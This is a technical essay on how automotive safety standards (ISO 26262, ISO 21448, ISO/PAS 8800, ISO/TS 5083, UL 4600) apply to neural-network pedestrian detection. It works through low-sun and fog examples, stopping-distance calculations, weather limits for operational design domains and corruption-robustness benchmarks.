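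The ASIL determines how rigorously the company has to work. In an example from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), graceful degradation is enough for software error handling at ASIL C, while ASIL D also calls for independent parallel redundancy. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 such software methods in the standard. They suit code that people write and can read, not fitted parameters. A team could apply all 83 to the software that runs the network, and the car would still fail to detect the woman. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), some of the standard's process requirements clearly cannot apply to machine-learning software at all.

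Treating an ASIL as a failure rate does not help much either. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) matches ASIL D to roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and B and C to 10⁻⁷. ISO 26262 uses such targets for random hardware failures. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the error rate of leading image classifiers at about 1 in 100. At ten frames a second, a network with that error rate would make 360 mistakes an hour.

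Most of those mistakes would be harmless, because the tracker bridges short gaps. But the errors come in runs, because the glare that hides a pedestrian in one frame also hides her in the next. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing her in ten consecutive frames would be only 10⁻²⁰. The risk depends on how long the runs last and when they happen, and neither a per-frame error rate nor an ASIL captures that.

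A low rating can also hide a hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a hands-off driver-assistance feature that switches on by mistake because perception wrongly places the car on a nearby motorway. They rate this S2, E2 and C2, a total of 6, so the function is only QM. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of its initial screening, so the same scenario needs a full evaluation of the remaining risk. Rating low sun as a rare situation would not exempt a carmaker from ISO 21448.

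### Working through ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning an incomplete specification or inadequate performance. ISO lists a lack of robustness to diverse environmental conditions among the causes and notes that this matters for machine learning. One could call the missed detection in low sun a systematic design fault, as ISO acknowledges, but the remedies differ from those in ISO 26262.

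The work starts with a specification of what the car should do, with which sensors and in which conditions. Small details can matter, such as the optical properties of the windscreen, which ISO mentions. Fine scratches on a windscreen spread light from a low sun across the camera image.

Engineers then look for hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that this search extends beyond the operational design domain. Engineers can exclude a behaviour only if each hazard it creates is generally controllable or harmless. Hitting a pedestrian is neither, so the manufacturer has to set an acceptance criterion.

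The standard offers several ways to justify that criterion. A manufacturer can argue that the car is at least as safe as a comparable existing system, or that its benefits outweigh the risks it adds. The manufacturer can also argue that reducing the risk further is not reasonably practicable, or compare the risk with people's lowest background death rate. These arguments can lead to quite different values of the criterion for the same car.

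The team then searches for triggering conditions. Low sun is an obvious one, but the team should also consider low sun on a wet road, or a sun that emerges from behind a building faster than the camera can adjust its exposure. If the risk looks too high, the team changes the design. It could add radar, retrain the network, or restrict the function, for example by lowering the speed when the car faces the sun. The standard also allows the car to hand control to a driver, but this is not an option in a driverless car. The team repeats the analysis after any change, because a new radar, for example, might make the car brake for a metal drain cover.

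Once the design looks adequate, the team plans its tests, evaluates the known scenarios and searches for unknown ones. It then reviews all the evidence and recommends for or against release. The 2022 edition added a clause that requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field after release. If the fleet's records showed late braking at sunset on one street, the team would have to investigate.

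### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them.

| Area | Scenarios | Low-sun example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | Sun high behind the car, pedestrian well lit | Confirms by testing |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Sun low behind a pedestrian | Changes the design and tests again |
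| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Sunlight off a glass façade hides a cyclist, and nobody has thought of it | Searches on real roads and with test fleets |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | A sun angle that nobody has tested but the network handles | Nothing, unless testing happens to reveal it |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Discovering a hazard moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a successful design change then moves it to area 1. A team cannot show that area 3 is empty, so it has to argue that the remaining risk there is small. Tests on artificially corrupted images mostly address area 2, because someone had to think of each corruption before adding it.

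To turn an acceptance criterion into a test with a pass mark, the team needs what ISO 21448 calls a validation target. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for nothing. The accepted rate comes from how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If *A* is the accepted rate per kilometre and *α* the tolerated chance of passing an unsafe system, the test distance with no event at all is

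*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

With an accepted rate of one event per million kilometres and *α* = 0.05, the car has to drive 3 million kilometres without an event. If one occurs, the test has failed, and the engineers may not keep driving until the average improves, because that would raise the chance of passing an unsafe system.

For rare hazards the distance soon becomes impractical. The standard also describes a way to split the problem, which for low sun would look like this:

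rate of hazardous misses = rate of low-sun encounters × P( miss | low-sun encounter )

Suppose the manufacturer accepts one hazardous miss per 10 million kilometres. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million kilometres without a miss. If traffic recordings show at most one pedestrian encounter in low sun per 10,000 kilometres, the car may miss no more than one such encounter in 1,000. About 3,700 encounters without a miss would show this, with 97.5% confidence in each of the two estimates (the encounter rate and the miss rate) and at least 95% overall. The encounters have to be independent and typical, so 3,700 runs past the same dummy on one evening would be much weaker evidence.

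Redundant sensors can reduce the testing further if they fail independently. A camera and radar meet this condition in low sun but not in snow.

Betschinske and colleagues, funded by the supplier Continental, assessed ten ways to reduce road testing. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also found no general agreement on how much testing is enough, so an assessor has no standard figure to use and must judge the manufacturer's reasoning for its test distance.

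### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for the network itself

ISO 21448 helps the team identify low sun as a triggering condition but gives limited guidance on the network that fails there. ISO/PAS 8800 provides much of that guidance. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which can be issued before a full international standard exists. It extends the two older standards to AI elements and focuses on machine learning. The vehicle's engineers remain responsible for hazard analysis.

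*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows which standards apply to a simpler product, an AI system that estimates how much charge a battery holds. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, and ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts. The product doesn't need ISO 21448 because it has no complex sensors, but a pedestrian detector needs all three standards.

The lifecycle begins when the vehicle's engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI system. Its developers refine these into requirements they can test, choose a type of model, specify and collect data, train the network, and verify it. They then validate it inside the vehicle and plan how to monitor it in service. They often return to an earlier stage because of test results. If the network meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the developers have to report this to the vehicle's engineers,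 a duty that is especially relevant to weather. For example, they might report that the network is unreliable when the sun is within 15 degrees of the camera's axis, and the car could then slow down in those conditions.

Datasets have their own lifecycle, with requirements, design, checks and maintenance, and each data requirement has to trace back to a safety requirement. The developers also analyse how the data could make the network unsafe. For low sun, the obvious gap is too few pictures taken near dawn and dusk. A less obvious problem is that the person labelling an image may not see the woman in the glare either, so the image goes into the training set labelled as an empty road.

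Robustness is one of several safety-related properties in ISO/PAS 8800. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists the others that concern the model as generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. In the paper's hazard analysis, missing an object in unfamiliar conditions counts as poor generalisation, and the entry for robustness covers deliberate attacks. Under ISO 21448, the low-sun miss would count as a lack of robustness. Anyone who receives a supplier's "robustness report" should check which meaning it uses.

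All this material goes into an assurance argument, which uses the requirements, data and test results to support the claim that the AI system is safe enough. The argument can use both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and an annex gives an example structure. It covers only the AI system and becomes one part of the vehicle's safety case.

### A worked example with stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), demonstrates the method on a camera network that detects stop signs. Stop signs are easier to detect than pedestrians because they stand still and look alike, but the same steps apply to pedestrian detection.

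Vehicle-level analysis first gives three requirements. The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It must hardly ever report a sign that is not there. The figure for this requirement is 99% per frame, but its wording is ambiguous. The network must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames a second. A network that missed three of those frames at random would score about 95%, and the misses would do no harm. But a network that found nineteen signs in every frame and never found the twentieth would also score 95%. Low sun produces this second kind of miss. A requirement for pedestrians should therefore limit how many people the network misses in every frame, as well as how many frames contain a miss.

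Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score for the developers, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and must be at least 0.90. It reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. The developers must justify the claim that this figure satisfies the three original requirements, which is hard because one average can hide a poor result on any of them.

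The robustness requirement is that the score stays at 0.90 or above across a table of conditions. The table has four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. A data requirement calls for samples of every viable combination. The project has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. Spread evenly across all 1,728 combinations, that is less than one image per type of sign in each.

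The images also come from German roads, but the car is meant for Britain, so the team removes signs not used there. The camera that took the images differs from the one on the car, but Hawkins accepts it because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. Heavy rain is under-represented. The team fills the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checks random samples of the AI's output.

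People who had no part in development assemble the verification data. They add extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with partly hidden signs in poor light. Fog is the main concern, and the stated aim is to show that the network performs at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. The team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images, and the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

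That result is not enough to show that the aim is met, because Hawkins compares the network with the 0.90 threshold rather than with a human driver, and does not convert a haze level of 0.5 into metres of visibility. It is also unclear whether 0.5 counts as the "high" fog in the robustness table. If it does not, the network has failed its requirement. For such cases, Hawkins sensibly suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the car drives only up to a certain level of fog.

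The use case lists glare in its table but reports no comparable result for it. For the pedestrian in low sun, an assessor would want the same kind of curve, measured on real images, because a network trained on generated glare may have learned how the generator renders glare rather than how real glare looks. The example is still useful as a template because it lets a reader trace a number in a test report back to a hazard on the road and see which steps between them are weakly supported.

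### Standards for the whole automated vehicle

ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025) covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It sets out how to choose risk acceptance criteria, derive safety requirements, design and validate the vehicle, and manage it in service. It also deals with matters outside the software, such as user training and instructions for first responders. One of its example designs adapts driving decisions to what the system can currently do, so a car would slow down when glare shortened its detection distance. An annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The specification exempts systems already in use or under development before its publication in April 2025, so for now it does not apply to many of the vehicles on the road.

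UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers products that operate without human supervision, so it does not suit a Level 2 car. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it prescribes the topics that a safety case must address. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the third edition, in which the safety case also covers infrastructure, services and support processes. If the low-sun argument assumed that a depot cleaned the windscreen every morning, the safety case would also need evidence of that cleaning.

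### Where the numbers come from

None of the five documents sets a minimum robustness score for a perception network.

| Document | What a company must do to conform | Further guidance | Minimum robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Follow processes that grow stricter with the ASIL | Recommended methods for each ASIL | None; hourly targets concern hardware |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Meet the requirements of nine clauses, from specification to field monitoring | Annexes, including the braking example | None |
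| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Set and trace AI safety requirements, manage data, test and argue | Annexes on metrics, design measures and argument structure | None |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Meet requirements for strategy, design, validation and operation | "Example solutions" and annexes | None |
| UL 4600, third edition | Address the prescribed topics in a safety case | Lists of prompts that design teams extend | None; no pass/fail criteria for safety |

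ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component, but companies set the thresholds themselves. Hawkins chose the 0.90 threshold for stop signs. Abbaspour and colleagues use the example of a module that checks whether the car is inside its permitted area, and they chose a requirement that it must lose less than 1% of its accuracy with noisy images and light to moderate rain or fog.

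They also require it to be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. These figures are inconsistent, because at five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in ten hours. Even thresholds that look precise need to be checked against the hazards they are meant to control.

These standards are voluntary, though a carmaker can make one binding on a supplier by contract, and a law can refer to one. The approval rules require a safe vehicle and a credible argument, and conformity with a standard can support that argument but not replace it. A certificate of conformity with ISO/PAS 8800 would show that the company had set robustness thresholds and tested against them, but the authority would still have to ask what the thresholds were. It should also note the edition, because ISO lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 for revision.

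### Do the standards leave too much to the manufacturer?

Under these documents the manufacturer sets the acceptance criterion, picks the metric, defines "high" fog, collects the test images and judges the result. Two companies could both conform even if one tested with the sun 30 degrees from the camera's axis and the other with the sun straight ahead. Pavlitska and colleagues compared nine standards and legal texts, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, and concluded that they do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, describes the necessary safety assurance for AI as "still not in place". *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) also finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles.

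ISO (2024) states in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed process or product requirements to be possible. UL describes the requirements of UL 4600 as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to them. Like a single fog test, a universal robustness score would not suit both slow shuttles and fast lorries, and companies would have a reason to stop improving once they reached the required score.

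This is a good argument against a single pass mark, but it does not justify letting companies measure the same conditions in different ways. A standard could require every manufacturer to report, in metres, how far away its system detects a pedestrian at stated sun angles and visibility levels, and still leave the acceptable distance to the safety case. Authorities could then compare how different cars perform in low sun, which they cannot do from a haze level of 0.5 or a rain setting of "high".

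## Setting weather limits and deriving what the network must detect

A specification might state that a car "works in light fog". Meteorologists define fog as visibility below one kilometre, so one engineer could test the car at 800 metres of visibility and another at 200, and both would be following the specification. Neither could fail the car, because the specification doesn't define what counts as working. To make it testable, the carmaker has to specify the visibility, calculate how far ahead the car must detect a pedestrian at a given speed, and use that distance to set requirements for the perception network.

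### Putting numbers on the weather

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), which engineers usually call ISO 34503, is the international standard for describing an operational design domain. It groups conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and moving road users. The description must be testable and its boundary objective, so that a tester can tell whether a scenario is inside the domain, at its edge or outside it. If the limit is 50 metres of visibility, a team might test at 60 metres to see whether the car drives safely, and at 40 metres to see whether it either does not start driving itself or safely stops doing so.

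The standard also distinguishes the conditions the system can handle from the "target operational domain", the conditions in which it will actually operate. If a shuttle needs 100 metres of visibility and fog in the valley it serves reduces visibility below that on twenty mornings a year, the operator needs a plan for those mornings.

ISO 34503 grew out of a British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which sets out units and suggests bands. In *Operational design domain* (2025), BSI turned that specification into a guide to the ISO standard.

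| Condition | Quantity | Suggested bands in the 2020 specification |
|---|---|---|
| Fog and mist | Visibility in metres | None |
| Rain | Millimetres per hour | Light under 2.5, moderate to 7.6, heavy to 50, violent to 100 |
| Snowfall | Visibility, when snow alone reduces it | Light over 1 km, moderate 0.5 to 1 km, heavy under 0.5 km |
| Ambient light | Lux | Day over 2,000, night under 1, low light in between |
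| Sun | Elevation in degrees, and direction from the car | In front, behind, left or right |

One of Khastgir's examples is the Capri project, a trial in a London park that allowed rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and wind of up to 15 metres per second.

Even a number with a unit can be ambiguous. Ten millimetres of rain in an hour may fall steadily, or all within ten minutes at a rate of 60 millimetres an hour. Measured over the hour, both satisfy the Capri limit, but in the second case the vehicle drives through "violent" rain. Khastgir therefore requires a rain limit to include the averaging time and area. Under the light bands, a lit city street at night usually counts as low light because it has more than 1 lux, so a team that tests only "day" and "night" will have no results for it.

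Two showers with the same rain rate can affect a sensor differently. In *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024), the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory calculated how much signal a 77 GHz radar would lose in rain with the drop sizes they had measured around Britain. The losses varied widely at the same rain rate, because they depend on the size of the drops as well as the amount of water. They also pointed lidar at identical targets 16, 53 and 69 metres away. On a day of downpours and fog in October 2022, the same weather could strengthen the return from one target while weakening the return from another.

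They conclude that the weather limit itself is uncertain, as well as the car's measurement of the weather. They compare this to driving on a road with too few speed-limit signs, where a more accurate speedometer would not help much.

Limits can also depend on each other. In Khastgir's example, a car may drive at 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. Written rules can express this, but a yes/no checklist can't. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote an ISO 34503 domain in Pkl, a configuration language developed by Apple, so that software could check it. The software rejected a speed limit of 31 when the template allowed at most 30. Such checks catch slips and contradictions, but someone still has to show that 30 was the right maximum.

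### The published limits of one real system

Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT was the first Level 3 system that a company could sell to the public in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted it on highways in daylight at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The permit excluded "heavy rain or heavy fog", flooded roads, and any weather "determined to impact performance" of the system.

A tester can check the speed limit but would struggle with the weather limits. American weather observers call rain heavy above 7.6 millimetres an hour. Heavy rain starts at 25 millimetres an hour in the sensor grades by Zhang and colleagues, and at 31 for iHydro Sarawak (2026), a government service in Malaysia. The last exclusion is nearly circular, since it amounts to permission to drive in whatever weather the system can handle. The car has a sensor in the wheel arch to detect a wet road, and Mercedes-Benz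 presumably has more exact thresholds internally, but nobody could derive a fog test from the published permit.

Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had temporarily stopped offering the system on new cars, and Consumer Reports lists it as not currently offered on the S-Class. Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto. BMW has removed its own Level 3 option, which cost €6,000 and worked up to 60 km/h, from the 7 Series. It cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Neither company is on record as blaming the weather limits, but a system that needs slow highway traffic, daylight and fair weather all at once can't have given its buyers many chances to use it.

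### How far ahead the car must detect a pedestrian

Suppose the woman in the dark coat is standing in the lane in daytime fog, with 50 metres of visibility. A car at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at *a* needs this distance to stop:

*d* = *v t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With the same half-second reaction time and braking of 6 metres per second squared as before, the car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. From 100 km/h it travels 14 metres before braking and 64 while braking, a total of 78 metres, which is more than three times as far.

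The next step is to work out how much of the woman the camera can still see at those distances. Khastgir defines visibility as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Light in uniform fog fades as exp(−*βd*), where *β* measures how thick the fog is. Setting this to 5% at the visibility distance *V* gives *βV* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so *β* = 3/*V*. The contrast between a dark object and the bright fog behind it fades at the same rate:

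remaining contrast = exp(−3*d* / *V*)

When fog limits visibility to 50 metres, an object keeps about 25% of its contrast at 23 metres but only 1% at 78 metres. At 78 metres, even a black coat in front of white fog would differ from its surroundings by about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, a difference that image noise can easily hide.

Suppose tests show that the network detects her reliably in this fog up to 30 metres away, the distance at which 17% of the contrast remains. Solving the stopping formula for *v* gives a top speed of about 58 km/h. That figure is sensitive to the assumptions behind it.

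| Change to the example | Top speed |
|---|---|
| None | 58 km/h |
| Reaction takes 1 second | 50 km/h |
| A cold, wet road limits braking to 4 m/s² | 49 km/h |
| Both of the above | 43 km/h |
| Visibility is really 40 metres | 51 km/h |

The last row assumes that the network always needs the same 17% of contrast, so its detection distance shrinks to 24 metres. If the car measured visibility as 50 metres when it was really 40, and drove at 58 km/h, it would hit the woman at about 31 km/h. The carmaker should therefore set the limit far enough below 58 km/h to cover errors in the car's visibility estimate.

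The calculation also assumes a level road, full braking from the moment the brakes engage, and a woman standing still with only fog between her and the car. The car stops just as it reaches her. The contrast formula applies to a camera in daylight, with the woman outlined against the fog. At night the headlamps light up the fog between her and the camera, which can make her harder to detect. Visibility is a measure for visible light, so lidar and radar need their own measurements.

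On the same assumptions, the car could do 39 km/h with 25 metres of visibility and 86 km/h with 100 metres. A carmaker could write this into the operational design domain as a speed limit that falls as visibility falls. It shouldn't extend the calculation to much longer distances without testing, because a distant pedestrian covers fewer pixels and may become too small to detect before her contrast becomes too low.

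### From a distance to requirements for the network

Suppose the carmaker settles on 50 km/h when visibility is 50 metres. The half-second reaction time has to cover everything from the first image of the woman to full braking. By the EU's figures for cars with belted passengers, braking takes 0.1 seconds to start, and its gradual build-up adds the equivalent of about 0.15 seconds of delay. If computing takes 0.05 seconds, 0.2 seconds remain for the tracker to confirm that the detection is a real object. At ten frames a second, that is just enough for a tracker that needs three detections, if it gets them in consecutive frames.

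The car has some spare time, though, because the network can detect her from 30 metres away and the car needs only 23 metres to stop. At 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres per frame, so the camera takes eight frames while she is between 30 and 20 metres away. The car can stop in time if the network detects her in any three of them.

As with the stop signs, a per-image score can't show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on the same people. If the network detected pedestrians in 90% of foggy images and its misses were independent, it would get fewer than three detections out of eight, and the car would brake too late, in only about 1 encounter in 43,000. If the network instead missed the same one pedestrian in ten in every image, the car would brake too late in 1 encounter in 10.

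The requirement should therefore count encounters, where one encounter is the car's whole approach to one person. It could look like this.

| Item | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Daylight over 2,000 lux, visibility of at least 50 m, dry road |
| Speed | At most 50 km/h |
| Objects | Adults, children, wheelchair users and cyclists, including anyone who has fallen |
| Range | Reliable detection from 30 m |
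| Confirmation | A confirmed track by the time the person is 20 m away |
| Misses | A late or missing track in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 |
| False alarms | At most one needless braking per 10,000 km in fog |

The distances follow from the calculation above. The last two figures are placeholders that the carmaker would replace with values from its risk calculation. About 3,000 independent encounters without a late track would show, with 95% confidence, that the network meets the requirement on misses.

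The list of objects needs as much care as the distances. In a camera image, a child 1.1 metres tall at 20 metres appears as tall as a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres, so the child may determine the safe speed. Some classification errors hardly matter, since the car should brake for a cyclist even if the network labels her as a pedestrian. Labelling a crouching child as a litter bin is much worse, because the planner will not allow for the child running into the road.

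False alarms need a limit because needless braking is particularly dangerous in fog, when the driver behind may notice too late. Requiring more detections before confirming a track removes boxes that flicker on and off, but with each extra frame the car travels another 1.4 metres at 50 km/h, or 2.8 metres at 100 km/h, before the track is confirmed. It also doesn't remove persistent false alarms, such as those caused by a poster of a person at a bus stop.

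Average precision, the kind of score Hawkins set for stop signs, is useful for choosing between candidate networks, but it can't replace the requirements in the table. It combines results from many confidence thresholds, although the car runs at only one, and it includes no distances or times. A new version could score higher by drawing more accurate boxes around people 10 metres away while getting worse at 30 metres, where the car needs to start reacting. The score can also fall because of errors that hardly affect braking, such as confusing cyclists with pedestrians.

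To test the table's requirements, the team needs an independent record of where the people were. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driverless car at a pedestrian crossing. The car's safety engineers would like to monitor the probability of a missed pedestrian while the car drives, but the car can't measure this directly. The specialists who built the network can only offer substitutes, such as the network's uncertainty, the weather and the car's speed. On a test track, the team knows where it put the dummy. In recordings from foggy roads, labellers may miss a pedestrian, as they do in low sun, so the team may need a second source for her position, such as a satellite receiver she carries.

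### When the network cannot meet the requirement

If the carmaker wants its car to drive at 100 km/h on a motorway in fog with 50 metres of visibility, the network would have to detect a pedestrian 78 metres away, where 1% of the contrast remains. The carmaker can improve the sensing, lower the speed or exclude such fog from the operational design domain.

More training may help the network use faint contrast, but it can't recover detail lost in the noise. The carmaker would probably have to rely on radar, which shows objects more coarsely, and would then need new evidence on misses and false alarms. That makes this the slowest and most expensive choice, though it is also the only one that lets the car keep its speed.

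Lowering the speed is much easier to justify, because the stopping-distance formula is simple and the team can check the result on a track. It is usually the best choice for a town shuttle, but on a motorway, a car doing 50 km/h in fog may be hit from behind by drivers who haven't slowed down.

If the carmaker excludes the fog, the car must still recognise it, as EU law requires, and stop or hand over safely when it forms during a journey. A car that enters a fog bank at 100 km/h and brakes at a moderate 4 metres per second squared travels about 86 metres before it slows to 50 km/h, including half a second to react. For most of that distance it is going too fast to stop for a person 30 metres ahead. An exclusion therefore works only if the car can recognise the fog before entering it or receives a warning. The operator also loses service on every foggy morning, which matters far more in some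 places than in others.

The most defensible approach for the motorway car seems to be excluding the fog at first and extending the domain once the radar evidence exists. Khastgir likewise expects developers to widen a domain gradually.

### How requirements go out of date

Even if a carmaker does all this work properly, a requirement can stop fitting the car as the car changes. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers, mostly in or around the Swedish car industry, between March and June 2025. The interviewees described perception systems that change faster than their documents and tests. Saeeda and Abraham call the resulting backlog "requirements debt", because the team saves time now but later has to redo work and repeat tests.

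New sensors are one cause, because an upgrade changes the resolution, range or field of view, and the design and test documents are not always updated. In the fog example, a replacement camera with the same number of pixels but twice the field of view would show the woman at 30 metres roughly as small as the old one showed her at 60 metres. The specification would still list detection at 30 metres, and the 50 km/h limit would still be based on tests of the old camera.

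Retraining the network has a similar effect. One machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that the main requirement for a new version was that any loss of performance be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This rule is sensible for a product with one overall score but risky with weather limits, because a version that detects more people on clear days and fewer in fog could pass, although the clear-day gain does nothing for a pedestrian in fog. A solution architect they interviewed described using the accuracy in the worst scenario instead. That suits a weather limit much better, as long as the scenarios include the densest fog the limit allows.

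Rules and methods change as well. One engineering manager said that authorities and test bodies now adjust tests for individual countries that used to all follow Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. A software engineer noted that changing the method of a risk analysis changes its scores. The allowed number of misses per 1,000 encounters could then change even if the car stays the same.

Sixteen interviews can show that these problems occur but not how common they are, and the study does not connect any of them to a crash or a missed pedestrian. It also contains little about weather limits. Schubert and colleagues do report a similar problem from a German research project with four prototype vehicles, where specialists were often unsure what information their colleagues needed from them.

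Machine-readable limits help with part of this, because software can flag a value that breaks a rule. But Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that their language has no built-in version management and does not trace a limit back to its source. The team would have to record separately which camera, network version, tracker settings and braking assumptions produced the fog limit's 30 metres and 50 km/h, and repeat the calculation whenever any of these inputs changes.

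## Measuring robustness to corrupted sensor data

The 50 km/h fog limit is based on one measurement, in which the network reliably detected a pedestrian from 30 metres away with 50 metres of visibility. Repeating that measurement on a track for every kind of weather, road user and distance would take far too long, so engineers usually start by corrupting recordings from clear days and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. The labels stay valid because the corruption doesn't change where anything is in the scene, and another laboratory can repeat the test exactly.

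### How a corruption test works

The team first chooses corruptions that match the car's sensors and weather limits. A shuttle that may drive in fog and drizzle but never at night needs tests with fog, rain and a wet lens, while tests in darkness are of little use. If the car has both cameras and lidar, each kind of weather has to affect the data from both. For example, in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), fog covers the images, weakens the lidar returns and deletes some of them depending on their distance. Snow also adds false lidar points, and darkness changes only the images.

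Next, the team applies each corruption at several severity levels, usually three or five. The software library *PerturbationDrive* (2026) fixes the type, intensity and random seed of each corruption so that others can regenerate the same images. It can also keep rain or glare consistent from one frame to the next, which matters for the car's tracker. The team runs the network with the same parameters and confidence threshold as in the car.

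Suppose a pedestrian detector has an average precision of 60 out of 100 on clear images and these scores in artificial fog:

| Severity level | Average precision | Share of the clean score |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 60 | 100% |
| 1 | 55 | 92% |
| 2 | 48 | 80% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% |
| 4 | 30 | 50% |
| 5 | 17 | 28% |

The five fog scores have a mean of 38, which is 63% of the clean score. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, call such figures mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC). When a test has several corruptions, the mean covers all of them:

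mPC = average over corruptions *c* and severity levels *s* of *P*(*c*, *s*)

rPC = mPC / *P*(clean)

Reporting only the 63% would hide the collapse in performance at severity level 5. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore recommends showing how performance falls with weather, lighting, visibility and severity, instead of giving a single result.

Averages over distance can mislead in the same way. If the network finds 96% of pedestrians closer than 20 metres and 40% of those between 30 and 40 metres, and the test contains equal numbers of both, it finds 68% overall. The car in the fog example needs to detect people from 30 metres, and the 68% average hides the fact that it would usually fail. The team should also report each class separately, because cars are large and easy to find, and a good score on cars doesn't show that the network can detect children.

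### From photographs to driving data

The method comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied their 15 corruptions to the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and called the result ImageNet-C. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they divided each network's errors by those of an older network, AlexNet. With *E* as the error rate, the corruption error for corruption *c* is

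CE(*c*) = sum over *s* of *E*(*c*, *s*) / sum over *s* of *E*(*c*, *s*) for the baseline

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption error (CE) over all corruptions, and lower is better. If we count 100 minus the precision as the error, the errors in the fog example add up to 310. If the baseline's errors added up to 350, the CE would be 310/350, or about 89%.

ResNet-50, a newer classifier, had an mCE of 77%. On clean photographs, it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so progress on clean images had carried over only partly to corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the test corruptions and asked those who did to disclose it. Earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur does not help enough with other kinds.

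Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, which contain many small objects, the average precision of a standard detector fell from 36.4 to 12.2, an rPC of 33%. The same detector had an rPC of 60% on a set of simpler photographs. The size of the change to an image was a poor predictor of the loss in precision. Noise that altered only a few pixels reduced precision far more than fog, which alters every pixel but leaves local shapes intact.

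Most severity levels have no physical unit. ImageNet-C generates its fog with a random-texture algorithm, so level 3 doesn't correspond to a particular visibility. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images with artificial fog, is more useful here because it specifies the fog's thickness *β*. The relation *V* = 3/*β* converts its three levels into visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. Michaelis and colleagues' detector scored 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 at these levels. At 150 metres, three times the visibility in the fog limit, it had lost almost half its clean score.

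Later benchmarks added lidar. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions for cameras, lidar or both, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include weather, sensor noise, distortions from motion and misalignment between sensors. The main test sets are KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, named after the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes.

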